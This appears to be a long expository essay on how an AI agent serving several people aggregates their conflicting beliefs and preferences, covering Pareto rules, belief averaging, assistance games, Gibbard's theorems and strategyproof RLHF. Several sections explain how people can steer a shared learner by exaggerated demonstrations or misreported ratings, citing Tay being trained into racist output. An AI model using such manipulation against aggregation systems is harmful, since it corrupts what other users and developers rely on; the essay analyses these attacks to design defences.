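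No-betting Pareto doesn't endorse the cake bet, but it doesn't rule it out either, because the split isn't better than the bet by Alice's and Bob's own beliefs. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) gives a *belief-neutral* criterion that does rule it out. If both gave red a 50% chance, the split would be better for both. If both gave it 90%, the bet would be worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and otherwise split it, which would be worth 27 to her and 6 to Bob. A similar improvement exists at every probability in between.

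However, the criterion leaves many options unranked. Always giving Alice the whole cake is also belief-neutral efficient, because any change that helped Bob would make her worse off. Like ordinary Pareto optimality, the criterion rules out wasteful policies without identifying a fair division.

### Averaging beliefs and adding utilities

Brandl also fixes the weights, so that the group averages its members' priors equally and adds their utilities on Dhillon and Mertens's 0-to-1 scale. The main new axiom applies when a group is indifferent between two options and a member who was indifferent to everything comes to prefer one of them. The group should then prefer that option too, provided that, for each option, the member's new belief and the group's earlier belief assign the same probabilities to its outcomes.

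Brandl gives an example of why the proviso is needed. One option leads to outcome a in the first state of the world and outcome b in the second. The other option always leads to outcome c.

| | Chance of first state | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second person | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Each person expects 0.9 from the uncertain option, so the first is indifferent and the second prefers the uncertain option. Full Pareto therefore favours that option. But if they shared any probability between 20% and 90% for the first state, both would prefer c. Averaging their beliefs gives that state a probability of 50%, at which the uncertain option scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and c scores 1.7. The rule therefore selects c, and in the cake case it selects the split.

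Such an agent can still learn. In the ten days of software tests, Ana gave each test an 80% chance of passing and Ben gave it 50%. If the assistant averages their priors at the start and then updates by Bayes' rule, its forecast after eight passes is 76%, the same as under Critch's rule. Critch's rule then gives Ana the whole free week, but this assistant still divides it, because 13 + 13 is more than 20. It uses the results to update its forecast, but not to change how much weight it gives each person's project. If it averaged Ana's and Ben's current forecasts each day, its own would stay at 65%, since neither of them changes theirs.

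The drawback is that Ana and Ben give up the gain that each expected from betting on the tests. Anyone who thinks that a unanimous preference should always count will regard this as a real loss to both. Those who consider the agreement spurious will say that most of that gain never existed, because there is no single forecast under which both of them could expect it.

Averaging has another weakness, which Mongin and Marcus Pivato call *complementary ignorance*. Suppose Ana and Ben's team has lost a signed contract that was equally likely to be in the office, in the van or gone for good. Ana has searched the office and Ben has searched the van, without finding it. Ana now thinks it is equally likely to be in the van or gone, and Ben thinks it is equally likely to be in the office or gone. A company offers to search both places. Ana and Ben would each gain 10 if the company finds the contract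 and lose 5 if it doesn't.

Both give the search a 50% chance of success, so each expects 2.5 from it. Since they agree on the probability, restricted Pareto requires the group to approve, and an average of their beliefs also gives 50%. But if they pooled their information, they would know that the contract is gone. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this objection to restricted Pareto, and adds that the planner can avoid the mistake, because anyone who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition can also see which possibilities each of them has ruled out.

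Treating a probability of zero as private information works if it reflects something the person has observed, but it may not. In Desai and colleagues' frozen lake example, Principal 1 wrongly gave slips a probability of zero. An agent that treated this as private information would have ruled out slips before taking a step. In Ana's case, the agent would need to ask why she has excluded the office, because her probabilities alone don't show the reason.

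### Groups that hold ranges of probabilities

Spurious agreement becomes somewhat rarer when people hold ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, because ranges can overlap. Danan and colleagues (2016) proved that a group that respects every unanimous preference can give all its members weight as long as at least one probability lies in everyone's range. With exact probabilities, the members' beliefs would have to be identical.

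Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that the problem returns if the group must also respect shared doubts. They consider the rule that if no member judges option X to be at least as good as option Y, the group mustn't either. Suppose Alice and Bob both put the chance of a red cake between 30% and 70%. At 70% the bet is worth 21 to Alice, more than the split, so she can't judge the split to be at least as good. At 30% the bet is worth 21 to Bob, so he can't either. Under the rule, the group therefore can't judge the split to be at least as good as the bet. Yet at every probability in their shared range, the split gives a total of 40 and the bet 30.

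Alice's doubt depends on one end of the range and Bob's on the other, so their unanimity is spurious even though they have the same beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura prove that when the members' tastes differ enough, the rule requires either that everyone whose tastes count has the same single exact prior or that only one person's tastes count.

They fix this by applying the rule only where tastes agree, which still makes it useful for shared decisions. Suppose Ana and Ben both gain 10 from releasing their software if it works and lose 20 if it fails, so a release is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 2/3. Ana puts the chance between 60% and 80%, and Ben between 50% and 55%. Neither judges a release to be at least as good as waiting. An earlier rule by Danan and colleagues would still let the group adopt Ana's highest figure, 80%, and release. Under Kurata and Nakamura's rule, the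 group must take account of every pairing of Ana's figures with Ben's. When it pairs Ana's 60% with Ben's 55%, it must consider some probability between the two. A release would be a mistake at that probability, so the group can't approve it.

The remedy doesn't help with the cake, where tastes conflict. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people without exact probabilities, because it requires some common probabilities that would justify the trade.

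### Whether the disagreement would last

The premise that disagreement survives discussion is a stronger assumption than it looks. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior can't "agree to disagree". If each one's current probability for an event is *common knowledge*, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal.

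The proof starts with all the situations that their common knowledge leaves open, grouped by what Alice would have learned in each. In every group she would give red 90%, because otherwise her 90% wouldn't be common knowledge. Averaging over the groups shows that their shared prior, conditioned on their common knowledge, also gives red 90%. The same reasoning about Bob shows that this prior gives red 10%, which is a contradiction.

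In Critch and Russell's model, the principals' beliefs are common knowledge, so if Alice and Bob are rational in Aumann's sense and still disagree, they must have started from different priors, because different evidence alone can't explain their disagreement.

In practice, much disagreement comes from different evidence. Suppose red and green cakes are equally common. One baker told Alice that the cake is red, and another told Bob that it is green. The bakers are independent, and each is right 90% of the time. If Alice and Bob share these reports, the reports cancel out and both put the chance of red at 50%. The bet is then worth 15 to each, so they prefer the split. Even if they don't share the reports, Alice should wonder why Bob is so keen to bet.

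But people do keep disagreeing. As evidence of real differences in belief, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) cite the volume of trade in financial markets, betting on horse races and elections, and climate predictions that differ despite a large body of shared science. Not all such differences are reasonable, but an agent can't assume that more discussion would remove them.

Critch and Russell's footnote about disagreements that the agent cannot mediate can be read as an instruction for the agent to try to settle a disagreement before betting on it. Nascimento cites work by Ziv Hellman and Miklós Pintér that uses the gains people could make from betting to measure how far they are from having a common prior. A bet that looks very good to both Alice and Bob is a useful warning that they may not have told each other everything.

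The prospect of a bet can also discourage principals from sharing what they know. If Bob has peeked into the box and seen a green cake, he gets 30 by keeping quiet and 20 by telling Alice, who would then insist on a split. Critch suggests that principals might trade information for weight, with Alice giving up some control over the machine in return for what Bob knows. He also considers having each principal state their belief as a function of the other's, then looking for a pair of beliefs that satisfies both functions. There may be several such pairs, and he leaves open how to choose between them.

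### Keeping to the deal

Once the robot has seen a green cake, Alice and Bob no longer disagree about its colour. Alice now expects 0 from the policy but would get 20 from a split. Bob gets 30 from the policy, so he has no reason to agree to a split. Critch and Russell acknowledge that explicit bets would help negotiations only if the principals "remained willing to uphold the contract" after the bets were settled.

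If both Alice and Bob can force a split after seeing the colour, the loser always will, so the bet is worth no more than the split. If only Alice can, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, while Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 and would do better to insist on a split from the start. A loser who can't force a split might still ruin the cake for both. If the chance of this is k, the bet is worth 27(1 − k) to each, which is more than 20 only if k is below about 26%.

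The loser may also be able to trade for a share of the cake. If the cake is green, Bob gets all of it, but the second half is worth only 10 to him, while half a cake is worth 20 to Alice. If she offers to do a chore that lowers her utility by 15 and raises his by 15, both gain by switching to a split. Had they foreseen this, they could have told the robot to split the cake whatever its colour, and agreed separately that whoever was wrong about the colour would do a chore for the other. Each would then expect 20 + 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 15 = 32 by their own belief, which is better than the 27 from betting with cake.

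When principals can pay each other, it is better to keep the bet out of the agent's main task. They can still bet separately, and the shared work doesn't suffer when one of them loses. Separation matters more in long projects, because a principal whose weight has almost vanished gets next to nothing from the agent and has little reason to keep cooperating with it.

### Fairness

One reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues thought that human principals wouldn't feel good about insisting on Pareto optimality, since people often choose a fair outcome over an efficient but unfair one. Alice and Bob may well do the same. The theorem can accommodate this because utility covers the whole course of events. If an unequal division costs each of them d units whoever wins, the bet is worth 27 − d to each, and they prefer the split if d is above 7. A robot that measured only how much they like cake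 would still choose the bet.

Alice and Bob's contradictory beliefs also explain why both expect 27, the equality that might make the bet seem fair. An onlooker who agrees with Alice would value the policy at 27 for her and 3 for Bob, and one who agrees with Bob would value it the other way around. Only someone who gives red a 50% chance would value it equally for both, at 15 each, which is less than the value of half a cake.

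## Multi-principal assistance games and the incentive to mislead

Critch's theorem takes each principal's utilities and beliefs as given, but in practice an agent has to learn them from what people say and do. A sole principal gains nothing by misleading the agent, but when several principals share it, one of them may get more by pretending to want or believe something else.

### One human who wants to be understood

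*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and learns from what the human does. The human also knows this starting distribution.

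The game was a response to a weakness of *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is the best way to get that reward. A person alone in the kitchen makes coffee as efficiently as possible, so a robot watching them doesn't learn where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would take longer in order to show it these things.

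In an example from the paper, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is maximizing the value of her own items learns only that she prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values the two kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward is enough to give the human an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, without anyone programming either one.

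A robot assistant does better if it expects the person it is helping to teach it what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps someone build one of two block shapes. Placing a block at the side is the only sensible move for the shape she wants and one of two sensible moves for the other shape. If the robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone, this move can at most double the odds of the right shape. A robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore build it whatever she does. A robot that expects her to choose moves for what they communicate can identify the shape from one block. This shortcut works only for a special class of games, and exact solutions still require too much computation in general.

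### Several humans, one robot

Reading someone's actions as a lesson is safe only if they want the robot to learn the truth. In a *multi-principal assistance game* (MPAG), they may not. Fickinger and colleagues study a version in which N humans each have a private reward function Rᵢ. Each gives a demonstration τᵢ, which is a sequence of states and actions, and the robot then acts. It aims for the sequence τ that maximises

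W(R₁(τ), …, R_N(τ)),

where W is a social welfare function, in their analysis the plain sum. Human i chooses a demonstration to maximise

E[Rᵢ(g(τ₁, …, τ_N))],

where g is the robot's procedure for turning demonstrations into behaviour.

With one human, both expressions measure the same person's reward. With several, the robot's expression includes everyone's rewards while each human's includes only their own, so the game is no longer fully cooperative, even though the robot has no aims of its own.

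Suppose Ana and Ben's assistant learns how long meetings should be by averaging the lengths of the meetings that each of them runs. Ana likes 30 minutes and Ben likes 50, so honest behaviour leads to 40. If Ben lets his own meetings run to 70 minutes, the average becomes 50, which is exactly what he wants. To bring it back to 30, Ana would need meetings of −10 minutes. The best she can do is to end hers at once, which gives 35, and Ben can answer by dragging his out to 100. By this point the assistant is learning how far each of them will go. (The example ignores how much Ben dislikes sitting through his own overlong meetings, a cost that can help to keep people honest.)

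Fickinger and colleagues' real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks by sending it extreme messages and an extreme number of them. The extreme messages work like Ben's long meetings, because they pull a compromise further than an honest example would. Sending many messages exploits a separate weakness, which exists only where one person's input can be counted many times.

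### Favourites are not enough

Honest demonstrations can also tell the robot too little. Fickinger and colleagues give a small example with three options and two people.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Option B has the highest total but is nobody's first choice. If both choose their favorite, Ana chooses A and Ben chooses C, so the robot never sees either of them choose B.

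The robot could guess that B is a good compromise, but that guess would be wrong if the utilities of A, B and C were 0.6, 0 and 0.4 for Ana and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 for Ben. Their favourites would be the same as before, but B would be worth nothing to either of them, while A and C would each total 1. A robot that sees only favourites has to treat the two cases alike, so it makes the wrong choice in at least one of them.

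This idea underlies a theorem in the earlier of the two 2020 papers. Fickinger and colleagues consider a row of levers, each worth a fixed amount to each person. People take turns pulling them, and the robot sees which lever each person pulls but not what it was worth to them. After a set time the robot settles on one lever. Welfare is the average of everyone's utilities, and the robot's *regret* is the welfare lost over all rounds compared with pulling the best lever every time. If people always pull their favourites, then for some utilities the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the table, staying with option A loses 0.1 a round, or 100 over a thousand rounds. With a single human who always pulls their favourite lever, regret is zero because that lever also maximizes welfare.

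Occasional mistakes by Ana would help the robot. In a common model of imperfect choice, which the same paper uses, a person picks an option with probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the option's reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With β = 5 and the utilities in the table, Ana would choose A about 70% of the time, B 26% and C 4%. In the alternative case, the figures for B and C would be swapped, so a robot that watched for long enough could tell the cases apart. As β rises, Ana's mistakes disappear, and the robot loses this way of distinguishing the cases.

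So to get the highest total, a robot has to learn both what people like best and how strongly they feel. In his meetings, Ben exaggerated how strongly he felt.

### Gibbard's theorems

A *straightforward* procedure gives every participant a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved two theorems showing that few such procedures exist.

His 1973 theorem covers procedures that involve no chance. If the participants may have any preferences at all, a straightforward procedure must be either a dictatorship, in which one person picks among the possible outcomes, or *duple*, meaning it has only two possible outcomes.

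The theorem of 1978 allows chance. A straightforward procedure must then be a lottery over procedures that are each either duple or *unilateral*. In a unilateral procedure, one person chooses from a menu whose items may themselves be lotteries. (This version concerns strategies that remain best when a person's utilities change slightly, which rules out some borderline cases.)

A majority vote between Monday and Friday is a duple procedure, and nobody gains by voting against the day they prefer. Drawing a name from a hat and letting that person book the meeting is a lottery over unilateral procedures, and whoever is drawn does best by choosing their favourite slot.

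With three options and an ordinary vote, voting honestly is no longer always the best strategy. Suppose Ana, Ben and a colleague, Carla, vote on A, B and C, and the assistant settles ties at random. Ana's utilities are again 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If Ben votes for B and Carla for C, a vote for A makes a three-way tie, which is worth (0.6 + 0.4 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.33 to Ana. Voting for B makes B win and gives her 0.4. Her best vote depends on how the others vote, because if Ben had voted for A, she should have voted for A too.

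If the utilities of the three options are scaled to add up to 1, anyone whose second choice is worth more than 1/3 has the same incentive to mislead. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that one third of all possible utilities meet this condition.

Gibbard's theorems require each participant to choose from a fixed set of strategies and the procedure to turn those choices into an outcome, but they don't require ballots. In learning from demonstrations, a demonstration is a strategy and the robot's later behaviour is the outcome. If the world has finitely many states and actions and the task has a last step, the theorems apply whatever learning method the robot uses. If the world has only one state, the demonstrations are literally votes.

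The theorem requires that people's preferences be unrestricted, and Fickinger and colleagues argue that rewards in real tasks vary too much for a designer to rule many of them out. It also requires that the demonstration itself matter little to the person giving it, compared with what the robot does afterwards. If the demonstration matters a lot, the person gives up more by lying, and the theorem's conclusion can fail.

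The theorems don't say how often people will mislead a robot or how much harm they will do. They say that if a procedure has at least three possible outcomes and doesn't simply hand the choice to one person, perhaps picked at random, then someone with suitable preferences has to guess what the others will do before deciding what to demonstrate. (A lottery may also include votes between two options.)

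### Exaggeration on a grid

Fickinger and colleagues tested this on *maximum-entropy IRL*, a widely used method that treats demonstrators as slightly unreliable planners. It describes each state by a few features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. It then looks for the weights under which the robot's expected feature totals match the average totals in the demonstrations. When the robot pools the demonstrations of several people, this average works like the average meeting length in Ana and Ben's case. A human who wants the robot to reach certain totals should aim for

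N × (the totals they want) − (the sum of everyone else's totals).

For Ben, this gives 2 × 50 − 30 = 70 minutes. On a grid, a person may not be able to reach the target, so their best option is to get as close as possible.

The test used a five-by-six grid, three features and a horizon of 40 steps. One simulated human always demonstrated honestly, while the other could exaggerate and valued the three features at 0.9, 1 and 0. The experiment paired this strategic human with two different partners.

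| What the honest partner valued | Best demonstration found for the strategic human |
|---|---|
| Only the first feature | The honest one |
| Only the third feature | A distorted one |

A likely reason is that the strategic human also valued the first feature highly, so a robot that pursued it for the partner still benefited them both. The third feature was worth nothing to the strategic human, who therefore had more to gain by steering the robot away from it. The strategic human's best demonstration changed with the partner even though the human's own preferences stayed the same, so the method isn't straightforward.

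The program that found the distorted demonstration balanced the reward the human collects while demonstrating against the distance from the target. Closeness to the target is a proxy for the reward that the robot's behaviour will bring later, so the result is an approximate best response. The program also took the partner's demonstration as an input. The experiment shows that someone can manipulate this method, but it involved no real people, so it doesn't show how many would try.

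Fickinger and colleagues show that a program can calculate the best-response demonstration in *polynomial time*, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Manipulation is therefore not too hard to compute here, as researchers on voting have sometimes hoped it would be in their field. The calculation is a constrained least-squares problem, which standard software solves quickly. The unknowns are how often the human takes each action in each state at each step. The rules of the world impose linear constraints on these numbers, and the distance from the target is a sum of squares.

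The result concerns only the calculation. A manipulator still has to know the features, the robot's method and roughly what the others will demonstrate. Colleagues who share an assistant may know each other's habits well enough to guess what the others will demonstrate, but strangers who rate a commercial model's answers usually won't.

### Misreported beliefs

Critch's rule also needs each principal's beliefs, which people can misreport. Bob can have a reason to lie about the cake even when Alice is honest and has no view about its colour. The NIPS reviewer of Desai and colleagues who expected honesty thought instead that rewarding accurate models "eliminates the problem of cheating". The arithmetic below applies the papers' formula to the cake's utilities of 0, 20 and 30, but does not appear in the papers.

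Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that the cake is red, Bob thinks there is a 10% chance, and their starting weights are equal. If both report honestly, the weights change as they did when Alice only pretended to be 50% sure, so she gets the whole cake if it is red, and the robot splits it if it is green. Using his own probabilities, Bob expects 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.

If Bob instead reports 50%, the colour no longer affects the weights. The robot always splits the cake, and Bob gets 20. Any report between 25% and 75% has the same effect.

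The reviewer was right that honest forecasts are the best way to gain weight. By Bob's own beliefs, an honest report maximizes the expected logarithm of the ratio of his weight to Alice's. But Bob wants cake, and the extra weight doesn't get him more of it. After a green cake, his honest forecast raises his weight to 64%, slightly less than the two-thirds he needs to get all of it. After a red cake, the same forecast loses him the half he would otherwise have had.

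In the original case, Alice really is 90% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Alice gains by claiming to be only 50% sure, as we saw earlier, and Bob's best reply is to do the same.

| | Bob reports honestly | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports honestly | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each person does better by reporting 50% than by being honest. When both report 50%, the robot sees no disagreement and splits the cake instead of making the bet that would have been worth 27 to each of them.

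These gains depend on the starting weights being fixed before anyone reports a belief. If Alice and Bob bargain over the weights after hearing each other's reports, they can benefit from being honest. When Alice's true figure is 50%, a starting weight of 9/19 for her would make the robot indifferent between splitting a green cake and giving it to Bob. Suppose it gives a green cake to Bob a third of the time and splits it otherwise, while a red cake still goes to Alice. She then expects about 21.7 and Bob expects 21, so both do better than with a split. Bob can get this deal only if Alice knows that he really expects a green cake. A different lie might still benefit whoever tells it, depending on how the two bargain.

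The reviewer's idea works better when people care only about their weight. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies workers who want influence or payment and who report probabilities, such as the chance that a road is congested. The platform later checks the reports against the facts, for example with data from road sensors, and adjusts each worker's weight for accuracy. Hao and Duan prove that workers report truthfully under this mechanism and that the platform's regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. However, their workers have no stake in what the platform does with the forecast. The mechanism also needs questions whose answers someone can check, so it can't be used to ask whose project deserves the week.

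### Raters who train language models

A similar problem arises when developers train a language model on the judgments of many people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes the language model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The standard model of the raters' choices is the one already described for Ana, applied to two options. Under this model, a rater whose utility is 1 higher for one answer than for the other picks it 73% of the time, and a rater whose utility is 3 higher picks it 95% of the time. A rater can therefore make a mild preference look strong by picking the same answer every time.

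*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that under two existing methods for learning from diverse raters, a rater can gain by misreporting her preferences. A method is strategyproof if reporting one's true preferences is always a best strategy. In one example, answers have two features, and one rater values only the first while the other values only the second. Answer *a* has half a unit of each feature, and answer *b* has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Honest ratings give *a* a total of 1 and *b* a total of 0.75, so the model learns to give *a*. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, the totals become 0.5 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*. The model then gives *b*, which raises her utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other rater's from 0.5 to 0.

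A single strategic rater, no matter how many other raters there are, can provably make the result of one of these methods almost arbitrarily bad. In the proof, this rater disagrees with everyone else and claims a strong preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

Making the method strategyproof also limits the welfare it can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters and no further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof turns the training problem into a vote and applies a close relative of Gibbard's 1973 theorem. Such a method must either follow one rater, whom all the others may oppose, or choose between two fixed answers, both of which may be nearly worthless. They propose taking the median of the raters' estimated preferences on each feature. This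 removes most of the gain from exaggerating, but it needs an extra assumption about which combinations of features the model can produce.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, without achieving full strategyproofness. It assumes that each group cares only about how often the model gives that group's favourite answer, which leaves out compromises like option B.

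Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more hopeful result with a different set-up. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the model always chooses between two answers. If each rater's vote on a question records only which answer they prefer, and more votes for an answer never make it less likely, honest voting is a best strategy. This fits Gibbard's theorems, because each question is a separate duple procedure. A rater's total utility is a sum over questions, so a rater gains nothing by voting falsely on one question to influence another.

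Standard RLHF becomes strategyproof in the same way if every rater always picks the answer they prefer and the training questions match those the model will face. When each rater also has the same share of the labels on every question, the trained model behaves on average as if it picked a rater at random for each question and gave that rater's answer. Raters then cannot exaggerate how strongly they feel, because their ratings carry no information about it.

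The model also can't learn who cares most. Suppose nine raters each gain 1 from answer X, and the tenth gains 100 from answer Y. A randomly chosen rater picks X nine times in ten, for an average total of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 100 = 18.1, whereas always giving Y would achieve 100. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case, choosing a rater at random can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best total. They also tested random choice on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. The loss was limited in all four, because none combined a few very strong preferences with a mildly opposed majority. The researchers estimated the preferences in these tests from people's choices, assuming that everyone had answered honestly.

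Raters may have reasons to lie even when the designer doesn't try to measure the intensity of their preferences. According to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), standard RLHF can implicitly rank answers by *Borda count*, which gives an answer one point for each alternative that a rater places below it. Under this rule, raters whose favourite is in a close race with one rival can help their favourite by ranking the rival last, even if it is their second choice.

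This work shows what raters could gain by misleading, but there is much less evidence about what they do. Hao and Duan cite findings that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, give false answers to screening questions to get better-paid work. This doesn't show that the same people would distort their ratings to steer a model. Someone who rates a few hundred answers among thousands of other raters has little influence on the result. When two or three people share an assistant, each has far more influence and is also affected by what the assistant learns.

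## Making honest demonstrations worthwhile

When Ben let his own meetings run to 70 minutes to raise the average that the assistant learned from, he had to sit through them. Fickinger and colleagues' remedy relies on this kind of drawback. In a *collegial* procedure, people get so much of their reward from their own demonstrations that misleading the robot isn't worthwhile.

Human i now chooses a demonstration τᵢ to maximise

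β × Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τ₁, …, τ_N))].

The first term is the value of the demonstration itself to the person, and β sets its weight relative to the second term, which is again the reward from the robot's later behaviour. This β is unrelated to the one that measured how reliably people pick their best option. When β = 0, a demonstration is only a message, and Gibbard's theorems leave almost no straightforward procedures.

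In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues note that demonstrations matter more when people give more of them, and less when the robot acts more often afterwards. If Ben runs ten meetings while the assistant watches, then attends a hundred that it plans, and cares equally about every meeting, his β is 0.1.

Suppose that each person's loss is the square of the number of minutes by which a meeting misses their ideal length, which is 30 for Ana and 50 for Ben. With β = 1, Ben's best reply to Ana is to run 55-minute meetings, and hers to him is to run 25-minute ones. Neither gains by exaggerating further, and the average is 40, as it would be if both were honest. In general, each exaggerates by 5/β minutes, as long as Ana's meetings stay above zero minutes. The exaggeration shrinks as β grows but never disappears, because a slight exaggeration adds very little loss. If both start out honest,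 Ben's first extra minute adds β to his loss in the meetings he runs and reduces his loss in the shared meetings by 9.75.

### How large β has to be

Complete honesty is possible when every lie loses the person at least some minimum amount of reward. Suppose that rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, that each person demonstrates one action, and that the robot then takes one action. Anyone who demonstrates an action other than a favourite gives up at least 1 unit of reward, which counts as β. The robot's action is worth between 0 and M to them, so lying can gain them at most M. If β is greater than M, honesty is better for them, whatever procedure the robot uses and whatever the others do.

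If rewards needn't be whole numbers, a person who lies gives up at least β times the gap between their best reward and the next one down. Ana valued options A, B and C at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so she is honest if β is above 0.6/0.2 = 3.

Fickinger and colleagues conclude that every mechanism is then straightforward. Strictly, their argument shows only that people demonstrate one of their favourites. Someone who likes A and B equally and dislikes C still has to guess which of the two the others support, but this does little harm because demonstrating either one is honest.

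A more serious problem is that the paper states the same bound for tasks of any length. If rewards add up over T steps, as they do in its formulas, a principal who lies in one step may lose only β, while the robot's behaviour changes in all T steps.

Suppose Ana and four colleagues each make ten picks among A, B and C. The robot counts all fifty, then repeats the most common option ten times, settling ties at random. The options are worth 2, 1 and 0 to Ana, so M is 2, and her β is 3. Two colleagues always pick B and two always pick C. If Ana always picks A, then B and C tie, and she gets 3 × 20 + 5 = 65 on average. If she picks B once, B wins and she gets 3 × 19 + 10 = 67. If all four colleagues always picked B, she would do best to pick A every time. Her best demonstration depends on the others' picks even though β is above M, so the stated bound fails.

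The argument does hold if β is above T × M, which is 20 here. Measuring rewards per step doesn't help, because the penalty for a single lie is then only β/T. When rewards aren't whole numbers, a longer task also requires using the gap between a person's best whole demonstration and the next best, because two routes can differ by far less than any two single rewards that the paper's formula compares.

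A designer can also make people give up more to lie successfully by ignoring small lies. In the earlier paper, one procedure records only the option each person picked most often, and the robot then follows the majority. To misstate her favourite, Ana would have to pick something else in at least half of the rounds, losing at least 0.2 each time. With more than six rounds, she would lose more than the 0.6 she could gain from the robot's single action. But if the robot went on to act a hundred times, it would take more than 600 rounds for her loss to exceed her possible gain.

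### Three voters, three options

Smaller values of β still prevent many lies. In the vote among Ana, Ben and Carla, with utilities scaled to add up to 1, a voter could gain by lying if their second choice was worth more than 1/3 to them, the value of the three-way tie that honest voting would produce.

If β = 1, the voter also receives the utility of whatever they vote for. If u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the first and second choices, honesty brings u₁ + 1/3 and the lie brings 2u₂, so lying pays only if

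2u₂ − u₁ > 1/3.

Ana's utilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 satisfied the old condition but fail this one, because 0.8 − 0.6 is only 0.2. Someone with utilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 would still lie.

We can find what share of preferences each condition covers by drawing all the possible utilities for one order of preference as a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The line where lying just breaks even runs from the last corner to the opposite side. When people lose nothing by lying (β = 0), the line meets that side two-thirds of the way from the first corner to the second, and lying pays off in the remaining 1/3 of the triangle. With β = 1, it meets the side eight-ninths of the way along, and the share falls to 1/9. Fickinger and colleagues give these two shares, and the same construction gives 1/(3 + 6β) for any β, which is 1/63 at β = 10. The people still tempted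 to lie are those who barely distinguish their top two options.

The earlier paper gives 1/9 as the share of preferences that people could profitably misstate in an ordinary vote but not when their votes have consequences. By the calculation above, that share is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, and 1/9 is the share that people could still profitably misstate when their votes have consequences.

Fickinger and colleagues also returned to the grid where one simulated human had distorted a demonstration to steer the robot. Once β was above about 100, that human did best by demonstrating honestly, and the total reward from the robot's behaviour rose significantly. This threshold is hard to apply to other tasks, because the program uses a proxy for the robot's later reward, which puts its β on a different scale from the bounds above.

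### Getting people to reveal a whole ranking

Even when people honestly reveal their favourite options, a good compromise can be missed, as option B was when Ana's utilities were 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and Ben's were the reverse. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that elicits each person's full ranking. In this part of their paper, M is the number of options.

In each of M rounds, every person picks an option. The first time a person picks an option, the robot carries it out, the person gets its reward, and the option earns 1/t points, where t is the round number. Picking it again does nothing, so once Ana has had A, she moves on to B and then C. After each round, the robot stops with probability 1 − 1/2^(1/M) and chooses an option completely at random. This risk gives people a reason to pick what they like best first. If all M rounds pass without a stop, the robot draws an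 option with probability proportional to the option's points.

With three options, the chance of stopping is 21% a round, so the robot gets through all three rounds half the time. The earlier paper's description gives the chance of stopping as 1/2^(1/M), or 79%. At that rate, the robot would get through all three rounds less than 1% of the time, and the rankings would hardly matter.

For Ana and Ben, options A and C each get 1 + 1/3 points and B gets 1/2 + 1/2. Overall, the robot chooses B 30% of the time and each of the others 35%. The expected total is 0.66, compared with 0.8 for always choosing B and 0.67 for ignoring the rankings and choosing at random. So the algorithm does slightly worse than chance in the example that motivates it. Its guarantee covers the worst case and is a poor guide to typical performance.

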